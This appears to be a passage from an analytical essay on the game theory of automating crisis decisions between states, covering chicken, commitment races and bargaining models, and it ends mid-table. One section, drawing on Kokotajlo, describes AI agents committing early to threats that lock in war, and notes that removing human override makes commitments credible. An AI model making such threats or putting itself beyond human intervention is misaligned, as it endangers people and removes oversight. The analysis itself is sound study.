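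The cost of nuclear war does not by itself show that a rival will back down. Baliga and Sjöström read the Cold War as a series of games of chicken, in which the high cost of conflict makes the rivals' actions substitutes. But they caution that in their model, a state that does not challenge never risks a war, because it can always concede. If states feared a surprise attack that led automatically to conflict, a high cost together with a large first-mover advantage could make their actions complements. Two automated systems that might each strike first look more like that situation than like a contest over territory.

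Domestic politics may also make states respond to pressure with pressure of their own. *Democracy, autocracy and the likelihood of international conflict* (Tangerås, 2008) models leaders who differ in whether their supporters can credibly punish them for a conflict that goes badly. Democratic voters can, so their leaders choose wars more carefully. In the model, the states' policies are complements, and war is least likely between two democracies and most likely between two autocracies.

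Automation could change the kind of crisis two states face. Uncrewed boats put no sailors at risk, which reduces the losses from a fight, and faster reactions may increase the advantage of moving first. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, both changes make the states' actions more likely to be complements. This is an inference from their results, but they make a similar point about missile defences. A large fall in the losses from conflict can turn substitutes into complements, so that confidence-building diplomacy becomes useful where looking weak used to be dangerous. A state that adopted tough rules for a game of chicken might then be using them in a spiral.

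Governments can also be wrong about which situation they face. Baliga and Sjöström take the First World War as a warning about policies based on a mistaken view of the game. In their account, trench warfare had by then given the defender the advantage, but people in Germany and Britain still believed that the attacker had it.

### Rules that care less about the cost of war

Baliga and Sjöström also consider what a state might do before the dispute begins. It might lower its cost of conflict by building missile defences or a border wall, or it might hand its decisions to an agent less averse to conflict. They do not discuss machines, but an automated rule that gives little weight to the losses from war would be such an agent.

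In an earlier draft, Baliga and Sjöström (2017) say that such delegation is advantageous when actions are substitutes, which is the familiar argument for looking tough. When actions are complements, delegation need not be disadvantageous, because a lower cost of conflict, unlike a simple taste for pressure, also reduces what the state will concede and so makes a challenge less profitable for the rival. The standard classification leaves out this direct effect on the rival.

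Whether a lower cost of war makes challenges less profitable for a state's rival depends on how much the state would concede to begin with. Suppose war is so costly for North that it would give up the whole territory to avoid one. If the cost fell slightly, North would still give up the territory, so South's challenges would remain just as profitable. But North would be more willing to challenge South. This helps North if South backs off and hurts it if South presses back, as in the graded-pressure game.

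Suppose instead that North would give up only part of the territory. With a lower cost of conflict, it would insist on keeping more, so South has less to gain from a challenge and becomes less likely to make one. North's readiness to challenge stays the same, because the lower cost raises the value of fighting and the value of the share it keeps by conceding by the same amount. North therefore gains from the lower cost whether actions are substitutes or complements.

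On this account, the spiral result needs a qualification. A state whose rival presses back has no strategic reason to install a rule that readily starts confrontations, but it may still have reason to install one that does not readily make concessions.

Baliga and Sjöström analyse these moves for one state at a time, so they do not prove that both states lose when both make them. However, another of their results hints at what might happen then. They show that for two equal states, a small cut in the cost of conflict on both sides makes conflict more likely if that cost and the first-mover advantage add up to more than half the value of the whole territory, and less likely if they add up to less.

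If war is very costly, each state would gain by being the only one with a rule that slightly undercounts the cost. If both had such rules, they would challenge more often and still bear the full cost of the extra wars, so both would seem to lose. If the cost of war is low and the first-mover advantage is small, two such rules would make each state harder to exploit and reduce the number of wars. Both conclusions are inferences and cover only rules that depart slightly from the states' own view of the cost.

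### Choosing a leader biased towards war

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) is the closest published analysis of both states choosing their decision-makers, who in this case are political leaders. It defines a leader's bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased and weighs war as an average citizen would. A leader with a bias of 2 gives gains twice as much weight, relative to losses, as an unbiased leader does, perhaps because victory brings personal power.

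Each country starts with some wealth. War destroys a fraction of each country's wealth whoever wins, and the winner takes a fraction of the loser's. Before fighting, either country can offer the other a payment to keep the peace. If both leaders are unbiased and a country that accepts payment can bind itself not to attack, the countries never fight, because war would destroy wealth they could divide instead.

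In one of their examples, each country has wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. A leader with a bias above 1.5 then wants war. An unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid it, since a war would leave the country with 90 on average.

Jackson and Morelli let each country choose a leader with a bias of 1 or 3. If only one country chooses 3, it extracts a payment of exactly 10, and if both do, they go to war. They describe this choice as a hawk-dove game, also called chicken. With these figures, though, the country that pays is no better off than if it had fought. The trade-off is easier to see with a bias of 2, where the same formulas give a payment of 5. The table shows each country's average wealth, with country 1's first.

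| | Country 2 chooses an unbiased leader | Country 2 chooses a biased leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 chooses an unbiased leader** | 100, 100 | 95, 105 |
| **Country 1 chooses a biased leader** | 105, 95 | 90, 90 |

In the two obvious equilibria, one country has a biased leader and collects a payment, and there is no war. Only the country that pays is worse off than it would have been with two unbiased leaders.

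As in the strait, there is also an equilibrium in which neither country can predict the other's choice. Each picks the biased leader half the time, they fight one time in four, and each expects 97.5 instead of 100. This mutual loss can be calculated from the table, but Jackson and Morelli do not consider it.

When countries can choose any degree of bias, Jackson and Morelli prove that there is always a peaceful equilibrium in which neither leader has a bias below 1 and at least one has a bias above 1. Under some conditions there are also equilibria in which both countries choose such belligerent leaders that war is certain. Jackson and Morelli find these somewhat less reasonable, because a country would choose such a leader only if it expected the other's leader to be so extreme that no payment could prevent war anyway. If countries could not pay each other to keep the peace, each would want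 an unbiased leader.

War can break out when countries must choose leaders before they know what a war would be worth. In another example, the winner might take either 40 or 60 percent of the loser's wealth, and country 1 chooses its leader first, with country 2 able to see the choice. A leader with a bias of 3 extracts 10 if the share is 40 percent, but demands too much and goes to war if it is 60 percent. A leader with a bias of 2 avoids war in both cases but extracts only 5 if the share is 40 percent.

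By their figures, country 1 should choose the more belligerent leader if the probability of the 40 percent case is above 80 percent. If that probability is 90 percent, country 1 accepts a 10 percent chance of war and still gains 8 on average, while country 2 loses 10. In this example, uncertainty leads to wars that neither country wanted, but it does not leave both countries worse off on average.

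Jackson and Morelli say the cause of war in their model resembles Fershtman and Judd's delegation games, because countries have chosen overly aggressive agents. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat* later extended the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time. It finds that a country able to choose its leader always picks one biased towards war, and that war sometimes comes only after a long delay.

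These results apply to automated rules only if a rule can weigh gains more heavily than losses and can be bought off. Software could certainly do the weighing. But the biased leader gains by accepting a payment and calling off the attack, which the patrol boats in the strait cannot do. To get the benefits of a biased leader from a machine, a state would have to give it terms on which to stop, and the rival would have to know those terms.

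## Chicken: committing to stand firm or keeping the choice open

In the graded-pressure game, a state whose rival eases off under pressure wants a somewhat tougher rule whatever the rival installs. A rule that only lets the state stand firm is riskier. In the strait, the states were playing chicken, which game theorists usually illustrate with two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Installing a rule that only allowed standing firm benefited a state there only if its rival did not do the same.

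*Strategic moves and commitment*, a set of teaching notes, describes a driver who rips out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. The other driver sees this, so their best move is to swerve.

But the second driver can also throw away their steering wheel, and if both do, they crash. So neither committing nor keeping the choice open is a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the rival does.

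### What the extra step costs

In the strait, a collision was only slightly worse than giving way, but in the following invented example it is ten times as bad. North's payoff is listed first.

| | South yields | South stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **North yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **North stands firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If South stands firm with probability p, North gets −p on average by yielding and 1 − 11p by standing firm. These payoffs are equal when p is 0.1. In the unpredictable equilibrium, which is the no-automation benchmark, each state stands firm 10 percent of the time and gets −0.1 on average, and they collide in one crisis out of a hundred.

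Now each state can first install an unconditional rule that stands firm, with the same timing as in the strait. If neither does, their governments play the unpredictable equilibrium, and if only one does, the other yields. The delegation stage then has these payoffs:

| | South keeps human choice | South installs the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps human choice** | −0.1, −0.1 | −1, 1 |
| **North installs the rule** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

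If South installs the rule with probability r, North's expected payoff is −0.1 − 0.9r if it waits and 1 − 11r if it installs the rule. The two payoffs are equal when r is 1.1/10.1, or about 10.9 percent. Each state's expected payoff then falls to about −0.2, twice the loss in the benchmark.

The chance of collision also doubles, to about 2 percent. In 1.2 percent of cases, both states have installed the rule and a collision is certain. In another 79 percent, neither has, and their governments collide one time in a hundred. Collisions account for the whole mutual loss, because when only one state yields, its loss equals the other's gain.

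Changing these numbers would change the size of the loss but would not eliminate it. A state that waits gets the benchmark payoff if its rival also waits. If the rival has installed the rule, the waiting state must yield to an opponent that is certain to stand firm, which is always worse than the benchmark in chicken. Its average payoff from waiting is therefore below the benchmark whenever the rival might install the rule. A state that randomises between installing and waiting must expect the same payoff from each, so both states' expected payoffs are below the benchmark.

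When a collision would do more harm, governments are more careful, but the option to automate still leaves both states worse off. If each state loses 100 in a collision instead of 10, governments without automation collide in one crisis out of 10,000. With the option to automate, they collide in two out of 10,000, and each state's expected loss doubles from 0.01 to 0.02.

Making retreat less damaging could help more. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) compares future nuclear crises to chicken with several players, and suggests that a threat arising from something outside the leaders' control may be less of a test of wills. Stepping back would then do less harm to reputation and status. If the penalty for yielding to a machine were 0.5 instead of 1 in the example, each state would expect about −0.14 rather than −0.2. The mutual loss would disappear only if the penalty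 were 0.1 or less. Johnson nonetheless concludes that the risks of such brinkmanship outweigh any likely bargaining benefits.

### When only one state automates

As in the strait, the delegation stage has two equilibria in which only one state automates. Neither leads to a collision, and the state with the rule gets 1, so neither is a mutual loss. Anyone who expects both states to lose therefore has to explain why they would end up in the unpredictable equilibrium instead.

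One reason is that when the states are similar, nothing determines which of them should automate. Each wants to be the one that does, and an equilibrium in which North wins helps them little unless both expect North to win. If they shared that expectation, perhaps because North had prevailed in earlier disputes, it would probably have settled the crisis without automation. The right benchmark would then be 1 for North and −1 for South, and automation would change nothing.

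The consistent comparison is therefore between the unpredictable equilibria with and without automation. Comparing an unpredictable crisis with an orderly decision about who automates would credit automation with an agreement it did not create.

An exception arises when automation itself creates the difference between the states, as when only one of them has the technology. That state can install the rule safely, and its rival yields. Automation then removes the 1 percent chance of collision but lowers the rival's payoff from −0.1 to −1.

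### Commitments that are certain, free and permanent

Economists have studied more generally what happens when both players can limit their own choices before a game. In *Commitment games* (Renou, 2009) and *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009), each player first rules out some actions and then chooses among the rest. Making a commitment does not itself lower a player's payoff, and it binds the player until the game ends.

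Any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises is still an equilibrium outcome when the players can commit beforehand. An earlier version of the second paper, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), has a short proof. Suppose each player rules out everything except its equilibrium action. Each action is already the best reply to the other, so neither player can gain by making a different commitment. In chicken, North can bind itself to stand firm while South binds itself to yield, and the result is the same as if neither had been able to commit.

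Bade and colleagues add that players gain little if they can only choose between committing to a single action and staying completely flexible. The only possible outcomes are then the original equilibria and some of the outcomes that arise when one player openly moves first. In chicken, these are the same two outcomes, in which one side stands firm and the other yields. Being able to commit therefore does not force two states into a mutual loss.

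However, this reassurance does not cover the unpredictable equilibrium used as the benchmark above, because, as Bade and colleagues note, their theory does not apply to randomised choices in games with a finite number of actions. *Commitment robust equilibria and endogenous timing* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) covers this case. In its model, each player either commits to an action in the first period or waits until the second, when it can respond to any commitment the other has made. Van Damme and Hurkens prove that an equilibrium with randomised actions survives only if neither player would gain by committing before the other.

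In chicken, if both states planned to wait, either could do better by committing first to stand firm, which would give it 1 instead of −0.1. If both committed in the first period, each with a 10 percent chance of standing firm, either could do better by waiting to see what the other had done. The benchmark of −0.1 is therefore no longer an equilibrium outcome once the states can commit. In the example, either one state wins or both face a higher risk of collision.

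Dutta and Ishii (2013), in *Coordinating by Not Committing*, assume that making a commitment slightly lowers a player's payoff. They find that in games with two players and two actions each, if the players do not randomise over their commitments, at most one of them commits. When a rival has bound itself to one action, a player can avoid this loss by choosing its best reply later instead of committing. This rules out an equilibrium in which two states are both certain to automate, but not one in which each randomises over whether to automate and risks the other automating too.

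Dutta and Ishii set such gambles aside, partly because their model always has an equilibrium without them. But in chicken, the equilibria without gambles have different winners, so two similar states again have no basis for deciding who should yield. They also let players publicly give up the ability to commit. This helps players who want the same outcome, but a state that did so in chicken would leave its rival free to commit and win.

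A substantial installation cost, by contrast, can make both states better off. If installing the rule costs 0.5 in the worked example, each state installs it only 5.9 percent of the time. Each expects about −0.15 instead of −0.2, after paying for the rule, and the chance of collision falls to 1.2 percent. If the rule costs 1.1 or more, neither state installs it and the outcome is the same as in the benchmark.

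In other games, players who can rule out some actions and keep several others may both lose without any gambling. Dutta and Ishii give an example in which each player has three actions, a, b and c. Action a is best for each player whatever the other does, so without commitments both choose it and get 8. But there is also an equilibrium in which both first give up a, then choose b and get 6, less the small cost of committing. A player that kept a would get only 4, because the other would expect it to use a and would respond with c. The outcome with 8 each is still an equilibrium, so the players can avoid the loss.

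Commitment can also help both players. In an example from *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022), the first player always prefers an uncooperative action, so the second player protects itself by being uncooperative too, and each gets 1. If the first player gives up that action, the second can safely cooperate, and each gets 2. Bade and colleagues also find games in which commitment makes both players better off than in any equilibrium of the original game. Chicken differs because the useful commitment is to the action that causes a disaster when both players take it.

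### The race to commit first

As in the strait, a state that visibly automates first should win without a collision, so each state has a reason to go first. Van Damme and Hurkens call an equilibrium "commitment robust" if, roughly, neither player would gain by moving before the other. No equilibrium in chicken is commitment robust. When North wins, South would rather have moved first, and in the unpredictable equilibrium, both states would rather have moved first.

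Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers where this incentive might lead for advanced AI systems. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents make threats when they expect the other side to give in, and they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. It may do so before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other side, and two agents that commit this way can lock in an outcome that is disastrous for both.

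In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a fair demand. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments lead to all-out war. Neither intended to start a fight, and more thought before committing might have prevented the war.

Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee and avoid such an outcome, because the advantage of committing early pushes them to act before they have learned enough. Each would benefit from going first, even though they would all be better off waiting. To the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, Kokotajlo answers that software could make devastating commitments more easily than a person can and may be less restrained by concern for reputation. Kokotajlo holds these claims weakly and is not certain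 that the problem is a big one.

The economic models support part of this argument by showing why each side wants to go first in chicken and how simultaneous commitments can end in disaster. But they assume that players already understand the game, so they do not show that agents would commit before thinking it through. The argument may also apply less directly to governments, because they care about their reputation in future disputes and often take years to approve and build a weapon. Kokotajlo, however, expects reputation to matter less when the stakes are very high, as they are in the gravest crises.

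The worked example can show how much repeated chances to commit would harm the two states, even if both fully understand the game. Suppose they have several opportunities to install a rule before the crisis. At each one, they choose at the same time and then see each other's choice. The contest ends as soon as either installs the rule. If neither has done so after the last opportunity, their governments play the original game. The table gives the equilibrium in which both states are equally unpredictable throughout.

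| Opportunities to install the rule | Chance that each installs at the first | Each state's expected payoff | Chance of collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | none | −0.10 | 1.0% |
| **One** | 10.9% | −0.20 | 2.0% |
| **Two** | 11.7% | −0.29 | 2.9% |
| **Ten** | 16.4% | −0.80 | 8.0% |

Each additional opportunity to commit makes both states worse off. Waiting becomes less attractive because the rival will have more chances to commit later, so each state is more willing to risk committing now. As the number of opportunities grows, the chance of collision approaches 10 percent and each state's expected payoff approaches −1, which is what it would get by conceding the dispute at the start.

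The two states' choices count as simultaneous if neither state learns of the other's choice before making its own, even if they act at different times. The same is true of Schelling's letter-writers. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about AI agents, for which committing "first" depends on what each agent knows about the other when it commits, rather than on the clock. A state that hides its program until it is complete therefore risks wasting its head start, since its rival may commit in the meantime.

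*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that the first mover also loses its advantage if the second player observes the first move with even slight error. In chicken, North could still win if both states already expected it to. But if South expected North to keep human choice, it might dismiss a report of automated boats as a mistake and stand firm, so North could no longer rely on moving first to make South yield.

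Some ways of making a commitment easier to believe also make it more dangerous. Hammond and colleagues point out that a rival may believe an AI system's commitment only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which encourages a state to give up more control. North might persuade South that its boats will stand firm by removing their recall switch. But if South has meanwhile done the same, neither government can stop the collision.

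## Bargaining: when both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands

In Schelling's example of bargaining by post, the buyer and seller of a house may each mail a binding commitment before receiving the other's. The buyer may then be committed to $16,000 and the seller to $19,000, although both would have preferred either price to no sale. Schelling noticed that a party known to be unreachable by mail has an advantage. No letter can deter that party from committing itself, so the other knows that it can prevent a stalemate only by not committing itself.

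In chicken, players can only stand firm or yield, so two commitments to stand firm always collide. The letter-writers instead choose a price, and two moderate prices would be compatible. States can likewise divide many of the things they dispute, such as fishing rights or hours of passage through a strait. Economists have nevertheless found conditions under which two states that can bind themselves both try to take everything, even though they could choose compatible demands.

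### Negotiators who may find themselves stuck

Schelling argued by example, and Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, turned the argument into a model. Two negotiators announce at the same time what share of a prize they want. If the shares add up to more than the whole, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, perhaps in reputation. Each then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other has offered, and if both stick, neither gets anything.

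A negotiator makes a high demand hoping to be stuck with it while the other can still back down, but if both do this, both can end up stuck. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) analyzes a simple version in which each negotiator has probability q of losing more than the whole prize by backing down, and otherwise loses nothing. For any q between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which the talks fail with probability q², the chance that both negotiators are stuck. If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. For higher values, the result does not rule out an equilibrium in which the negotiators demand compatible shares.

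### Why both sides try for everything

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a starker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, North and South bargain over how to divide a prize worth 1. Each state either stays flexible or pays a small cost c to try to bind itself to a share. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, whatever share the state demands and whether or not the other state's attempt succeeds. A state whose attempt fails becomes flexible again.

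Suppose the two states split the prize evenly if neither ends up committed. If only one is committed, it gets its demand and the other takes what is left. If both are committed and their demands add up to more than 1, there is a conflict and neither gets anything.

In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) use the same kind of uncertain commitment and call a failed commitment attempt a "loophole". In their example, a government enters climate talks insisting that each country's effort should match its emissions per person. New evidence then shows that its own emissions are much higher than it thought, which gives its negotiators an excuse to reconsider.

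One can solve the game by eliminating dominated choices, which do worse than some alternative whatever the other side does. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) makes this argument in two steps for commitments that always hold, and the same steps work when commitments can fail.

1. **Small demands go.** A flexible state gets half the prize from a flexible rival, and from a committed rival it gets whatever the rival leaves. Committing to half or less cannot improve on either result, and it costs c. Both states therefore know that any commitment will be to more than half, so any two commitments that hold will collide.
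2. **Large but incomplete demands go too.** Suppose North considers demanding 0.8. It could instead gamble, demanding everything with probability 0.8 and otherwise staying flexible. If South turns out to be flexible, the demand for 0.8 brings 0.8 when it holds, while the gamble brings 0.9 on average (0.8 of the whole prize plus 0.2 of half). If South is committed, the demand for 0.8 brings nothing and the gamble brings at least that. The gamble is also cheaper, because North pays c only four times in five. The same reasoning eliminates every other demand between half and the whole.

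Each state has two remaining choices. The table shows the states' expected shares when q is 0.9, before subtracting the cost of committing. North's share is listed first.

| | South stays flexible | South tries for everything |
|---|---|---|
| **North stays flexible** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| **North tries for everything** | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.095, 0.095 |

If South stays flexible, trying to commit to demanding everything raises North's expected share by 0.45. If South makes the same attempt, North still gains 0.045 by trying. North gets nothing if South's commitment holds, whether or not North tried, but it does better by having tried if South's commitment fails and its own holds.

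Suppose an attempt to commit succeeds with probability q and reduces a state's payoff by c. Before subtracting c, the attempt raises the state's expected payoff by q/2 if its rival stays flexible and by q(1 − q)/2 if its rival also tries to commit. If c is smaller than both gains, each state tries to commit to demanding everything. Conflict then occurs with probability q², and each state expects (1 − q²)/2 before subtracting c, compared with 1/2 if neither could commit.

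| Chance that an attempt holds (q) | Chance of conflict | Each state's expected share | Cost c below which both always try |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 25% | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| **0.9** | 81% | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| **0.99** | 98% | 0.010 | 0.005 |

This is a mutual loss like the one the firms suffered when both owners rewarded sales. It can occur even when neither state makes a mistake and each knows everything about the other, including what it will choose, except whether an attempt at commitment will hold. According to Miettinen's (2022) later survey, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, the key finding of this literature is that costly commitments of uncertain success may make inefficiency unavoidable.

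Conflict would be less certain if commitments never failed. If q is exactly 1 and South commits to taking everything, North gets nothing whether it commits or not, so it stays flexible and avoids the cost c. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three outcomes here. In two, one side takes the whole prize peacefully, as when only one state automates in chicken. In the third, both sides randomise. With an even split as the fallback and a cost of 0.01, each side tries to commit to the whole prize 98 percent of the time, and they fight in 96 percent of cases. Even a small chance of failure removes the two peaceful outcomes, because the state that would have yielded can now gain by committing if its rival's commitment fails.

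The cost of committing also matters, even when it is tiny. If committing had no cost and each attempt held at least half the time, two states that each committed to demanding exactly half would have no reason to change course, since a state that asked for more would lose at least as much through conflict as it gained. With any cost, each would rather avoid it by staying flexible, which invites its rival to demand everything. Miettinen and Vanberg note that a small cost of commitment can make impasse much more likely than in Crawford's model.

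### If automation makes commitments more reliable

Ellingsen and Miettinen wrote about negotiators, but their result also bears on automated rules if a rule that no official can recall in time is more likely to hold than a leader's word. Automation would then raise q, the probability that a commitment holds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader's vow holds half the time and an automated rule holds 90 percent of the time. If both states replace vows with rules, the chance of conflict rises from 25 to 81 percent, and each state's expected share falls from 0.375 to 0.095. The expected share without automation is already below 0.5 because human governments can also try to bind themselves.

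Extending the same calculation shows whether both states would choose rules. Suppose one state's attempt holds with probability q₁ and its rival's holds with probability q₂. When both try for everything, the first state expects a share of (1 + q₁)(1 − q₂)/2. That gives the following shares, again before costs.

| | South relies on a vow | South installs a rule |
|---|---|---|
| **North relies on a vow** | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.075, 0.475 |
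| **North installs a rule** | 0.475, 0.075 | 0.095, 0.095 |

North and South each do better with a rule than with a vow, whichever the other has, because a rule is the more reliable commitment. Both therefore install rules, and both lose most of what they would have had if they had both relied on vows.

These figures assume that conflict is no worse for a state than giving up the whole prize, but in a grave crisis it may be much worse. Suppose each state loses an additional 1 in a conflict, equal to the value of the whole prize, and almost nothing by committing. If its rival tries for everything, a state then gains by doing the same only when q is below one third. Above that, the game is chicken, and in the equilibrium where each state randomizes, they fight in one case out of nine with either vows (q = 0.5) or rules (q = 0.9). Each state tries for everything two-thirds of the time with vows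 but only 37 percent of the time with rules, and this caution exactly offsets the rules' greater reliability. Each expects one third of the prize either way. The ability to commit still leaves both worse off, but replacing vows with rules does no further harm.

The version that fits a crisis depends on how much a state can demand. If the state can demand only control of one strait, a rival that dreads war has good reason to yield. If the state can also demand money or territory until the rival would be no better off yielding than fighting, the rival again loses nothing by trying to commit, and the original result holds.

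### When backing down is a choice

The main objection to Ellingsen and Miettinen's result is that they assume q instead of explaining it. In their model, commitments hold or fail at random, not by the negotiator's choice, and a demand for everything is as likely to hold as a demand for slightly more than half. Dutta (2011) attributes the likelihood of conflict in their model to this assumption.

Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, analyses negotiators who know in advance the penalty for backing down and then choose whether to do so. The penalty grows with the amount conceded. Suppose the prize is worth 1, the penalty is half the amount conceded, and South asks for half the prize while North asks for all of it. If South accepted North's offer, it would get nothing and incur a penalty of 0.25, so it holds to its demand. North's best reply is to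 accept half and incur the 0.25 penalty itself, which leaves it with 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it could have had by asking for half. Because North demanded everything, South would gain nothing by backing down, which strengthens South's commitment.

With these penalties for backing down, any division that gives each side between 25 and 75 percent can be an equilibrium, and none of these equilibria involves conflict. If the penalty were twice the amount conceded, the range would narrow to between 40 and 60 percent. In this model, stronger commitments bring the division closer to even without causing conflict.

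Other models in which negotiators choose whether to retreat also tend to produce agreement. In their laboratory study *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) summarise earlier work as finding that commitment typically affects only who gets what when both sides know the costs of retreat and chance plays no part in it. In Dutta's (2023) model, from *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, negotiators who reach an impasse can make new demands in the next period. They agree at once if they would always renegotiate a wasteful plan. Otherwise, agreement can be delayed while the two sides start with extreme demands and gradually soften them.

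Dutta's 2011 model falls between these models and Crawford's. When the two sides make their demands, they are uncertain how much each would lose by backing down, but they learn this almost exactly before deciding whether to do so. Dutta gives the example of Anna Hazare, an Indian campaigner who demanded an anti-corruption bill. The government rejected his demands, and nobody knew at first how the public would react. Hazare then gained so much support that retreating would have seriously damaged his credibility. The government had less to lose, and it backed down.

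If the cost of retreat can take any value from zero to more than the whole prize, Dutta finds that neither side will demand everything in equilibrium. When both sides face the same uncertain cost, no equilibrium ends in disagreement. When their costs are independent, no equilibrium ends in disagreement if high costs are likely enough. But if the cost is always either zero or prohibitive, an equilibrium with disagreement still exists, even when both sides can see the costs.

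This objection is weaker against a fully automated rule than against a negotiator's promise. The patrol boats' response does not depend on the cost of retreat, and a government without a recall switch has no decision left to make once the crisis begins. Retreat is either available or impossible, which is close to the case in which disagreement survives. But a government that keeps an override might be more willing to use it when the rule commits it to a demand that the rival cannot accept. The chance that the rule holds would then depend on the demand, contrary to the assumption behind q².

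### Other conditions for the result

For conflict to arise, the commitments also have to last. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, describe the conflict result as applying to irreversible commitments that the parties can attempt only before negotiations begin. In their own model, the parties take turns making offers, and every commitment lapses after one round. The parties always agree immediately, because the one making an offer has no need to commit and the other can safely commit to a large share. If commitments instead wear off at random times, bargaining can become a war of attrition, in which each side tries to outlast the other.

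Repeated dealings can also make moderate demands worthwhile. In Pei's model, two parties divide a new prize in every period, and if both stay flexible they use the last division on which they did not clash. A party that concedes everything once therefore sets a precedent against itself. When both are patient and committing reduces a party's payoff only slightly, there are equilibria in which each commits to exactly half in almost every period. They very occasionally demand everything, which is enough to deter the other from staying flexible to avoid that small loss. The same game also has wasteful equilibria, and Pei assumes that every commitment holds. States that face each other in a long series of small disputes resemble these parties more than do states facing a single crisis that could destroy them.

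Private information about who is really committed accompanies disagreement in Crawford's model, but it can also accompany agreement. In a 1999 model by Shinsuke Kambe, negotiators may also become irrevocably bound to their demands without the other side knowing, yet Miettinen and Vanberg report that agreement can be immediate. Kambe's negotiators have more than one chance to give way, since each can keep holding out or lower its demand. Dutta's 2012 thesis explains that this gives them a reason to moderate their demands, because the side with the lower demand can force the other to concede first. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* considers negotiators who are unlikely to be truly bound. As their power to commit shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches the generalised Nash bargaining solution, a standard efficient division.

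The forecast that two states with irrevocable rules would fight with probability q² applies only when each side gets one attempt, the chance of success does not depend on the demand, and neither side loses more by fighting than by conceding what the other wants.

### Leaders who promise too much in public

Governments already bind themselves through public promises. Schelling described national representatives who make statements before a negotiation to arouse a public opinion that will not permit concessions. *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) models this tactic. Each negotiator can publicly promise a certain result and suffers politically at home for accepting less. The promise gives the negotiator leverage because the other side knows it would have to concede more to make a deal acceptable.

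Leventoğlu and Tarar find that when two negotiators face similar penalties for settling below their public demands, they can end up in a prisoner's dilemma in which both demand so much that no deal can satisfy both. If each leader promises voters 60 percent and they settle for half, both have to answer for the missing 10 percentage points, although neither has gained an advantage over the other. Leventoğlu and Tarar see this as a reason to negotiate in secret.

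The loss here is a political penalty, and the leaders can still reach a deal. Dutta notes in a 2012 thesis that the inefficiency in this model approaches zero as the negotiators approach perfect patience. In a crisis, the outcome can be worse. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2009), in *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, find that public commitments by both sides can lead to war even when neither has private information.

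An invented example shows how such promises can lead to war. Two states dispute something worth 1. War would leave each with 0.3 on average, so both prefer to war any split that gives each more than 0.3. Each leader promises to obtain 0.7 and would lose 0.5 for accepting less. Even a share just below 0.7 would be worth only about 0.2 to a leader, less than the 0.3 expected from war. Neither leader will accept less than 0.7, and they cannot both have that much, so the states fight even though everyone knows all the figures.

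Each leader also has a clear reason to make the promise. If only one does, that leader will accept nothing below 0.7, and the other can do no better than concede and keep 0.3. If they would otherwise have split the prize evenly, the promise raises the share of the leader who made it from 0.5 to 0.7. If the other leader has made the promise, holding back and conceding gives 0.3, and promising too leads to war, which also gives 0.3. Making the promise can therefore help and, in this example, never hurts, much as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's game.

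### How a promise differs from an automated rule

A leader can break a promise and accept the penalty, and voters may forgive a retreat if circumstances change, as with the new emissions figures in the climate talks. An automated rule responds to new circumstances only if its designers have provided for them. A rule that cannot stop acts as if the penalty for retreat were unlimited, so the war result may apply more readily to rules than to promises. The political penalties in Leventoğlu and Tarar's 2005 model apply less readily to rules, because software cannot lose an election and a state whose rule never has to act may pay only for the system itself.

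Public promises and automated rules also differ in who can use them. Schelling observed that democratic and totalitarian governments may not be equally able to bind themselves through public opinion. If only one side can make binding promises, it gains leverage without facing a matching commitment. An automated rule does not depend on voters, so either kind of government could use one to bind itself. That would make it more likely that both sides commit to incompatible demands and both lose, though each government would still have to convince its rival that its rule was real.

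Schelling suggested that parties who both fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret. Without an audience, a leader has no public promise to break and is free to compromise. Secrecy would not work in the same way for automated responses, because hiding a rule removes its influence on the rival but leaves the rule in force.

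## The prisoner's dilemma: two places where it can appear

The owners who rewarded sales faced a prisoner's dilemma when they chose their managers' contracts, as did the bargaining states when they replaced vows with rules. Writers on international relations more often apply the name to the conflict itself, in which each state does best to attack or to arm whatever the other does. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, report that conflict scholars almost immediately used the game to explain costly arms races that left neither side more secure. But the choice to automate can be a prisoner's dilemma even if the crisis is not, and automation does not necessarily worsen a crisis that is already one.

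### A crisis in which attack is always the best reply

In this invented crisis, North and South each decide once whether to attack. North's payoff comes first.

| | South holds back | South attacks |
|---|---|---|
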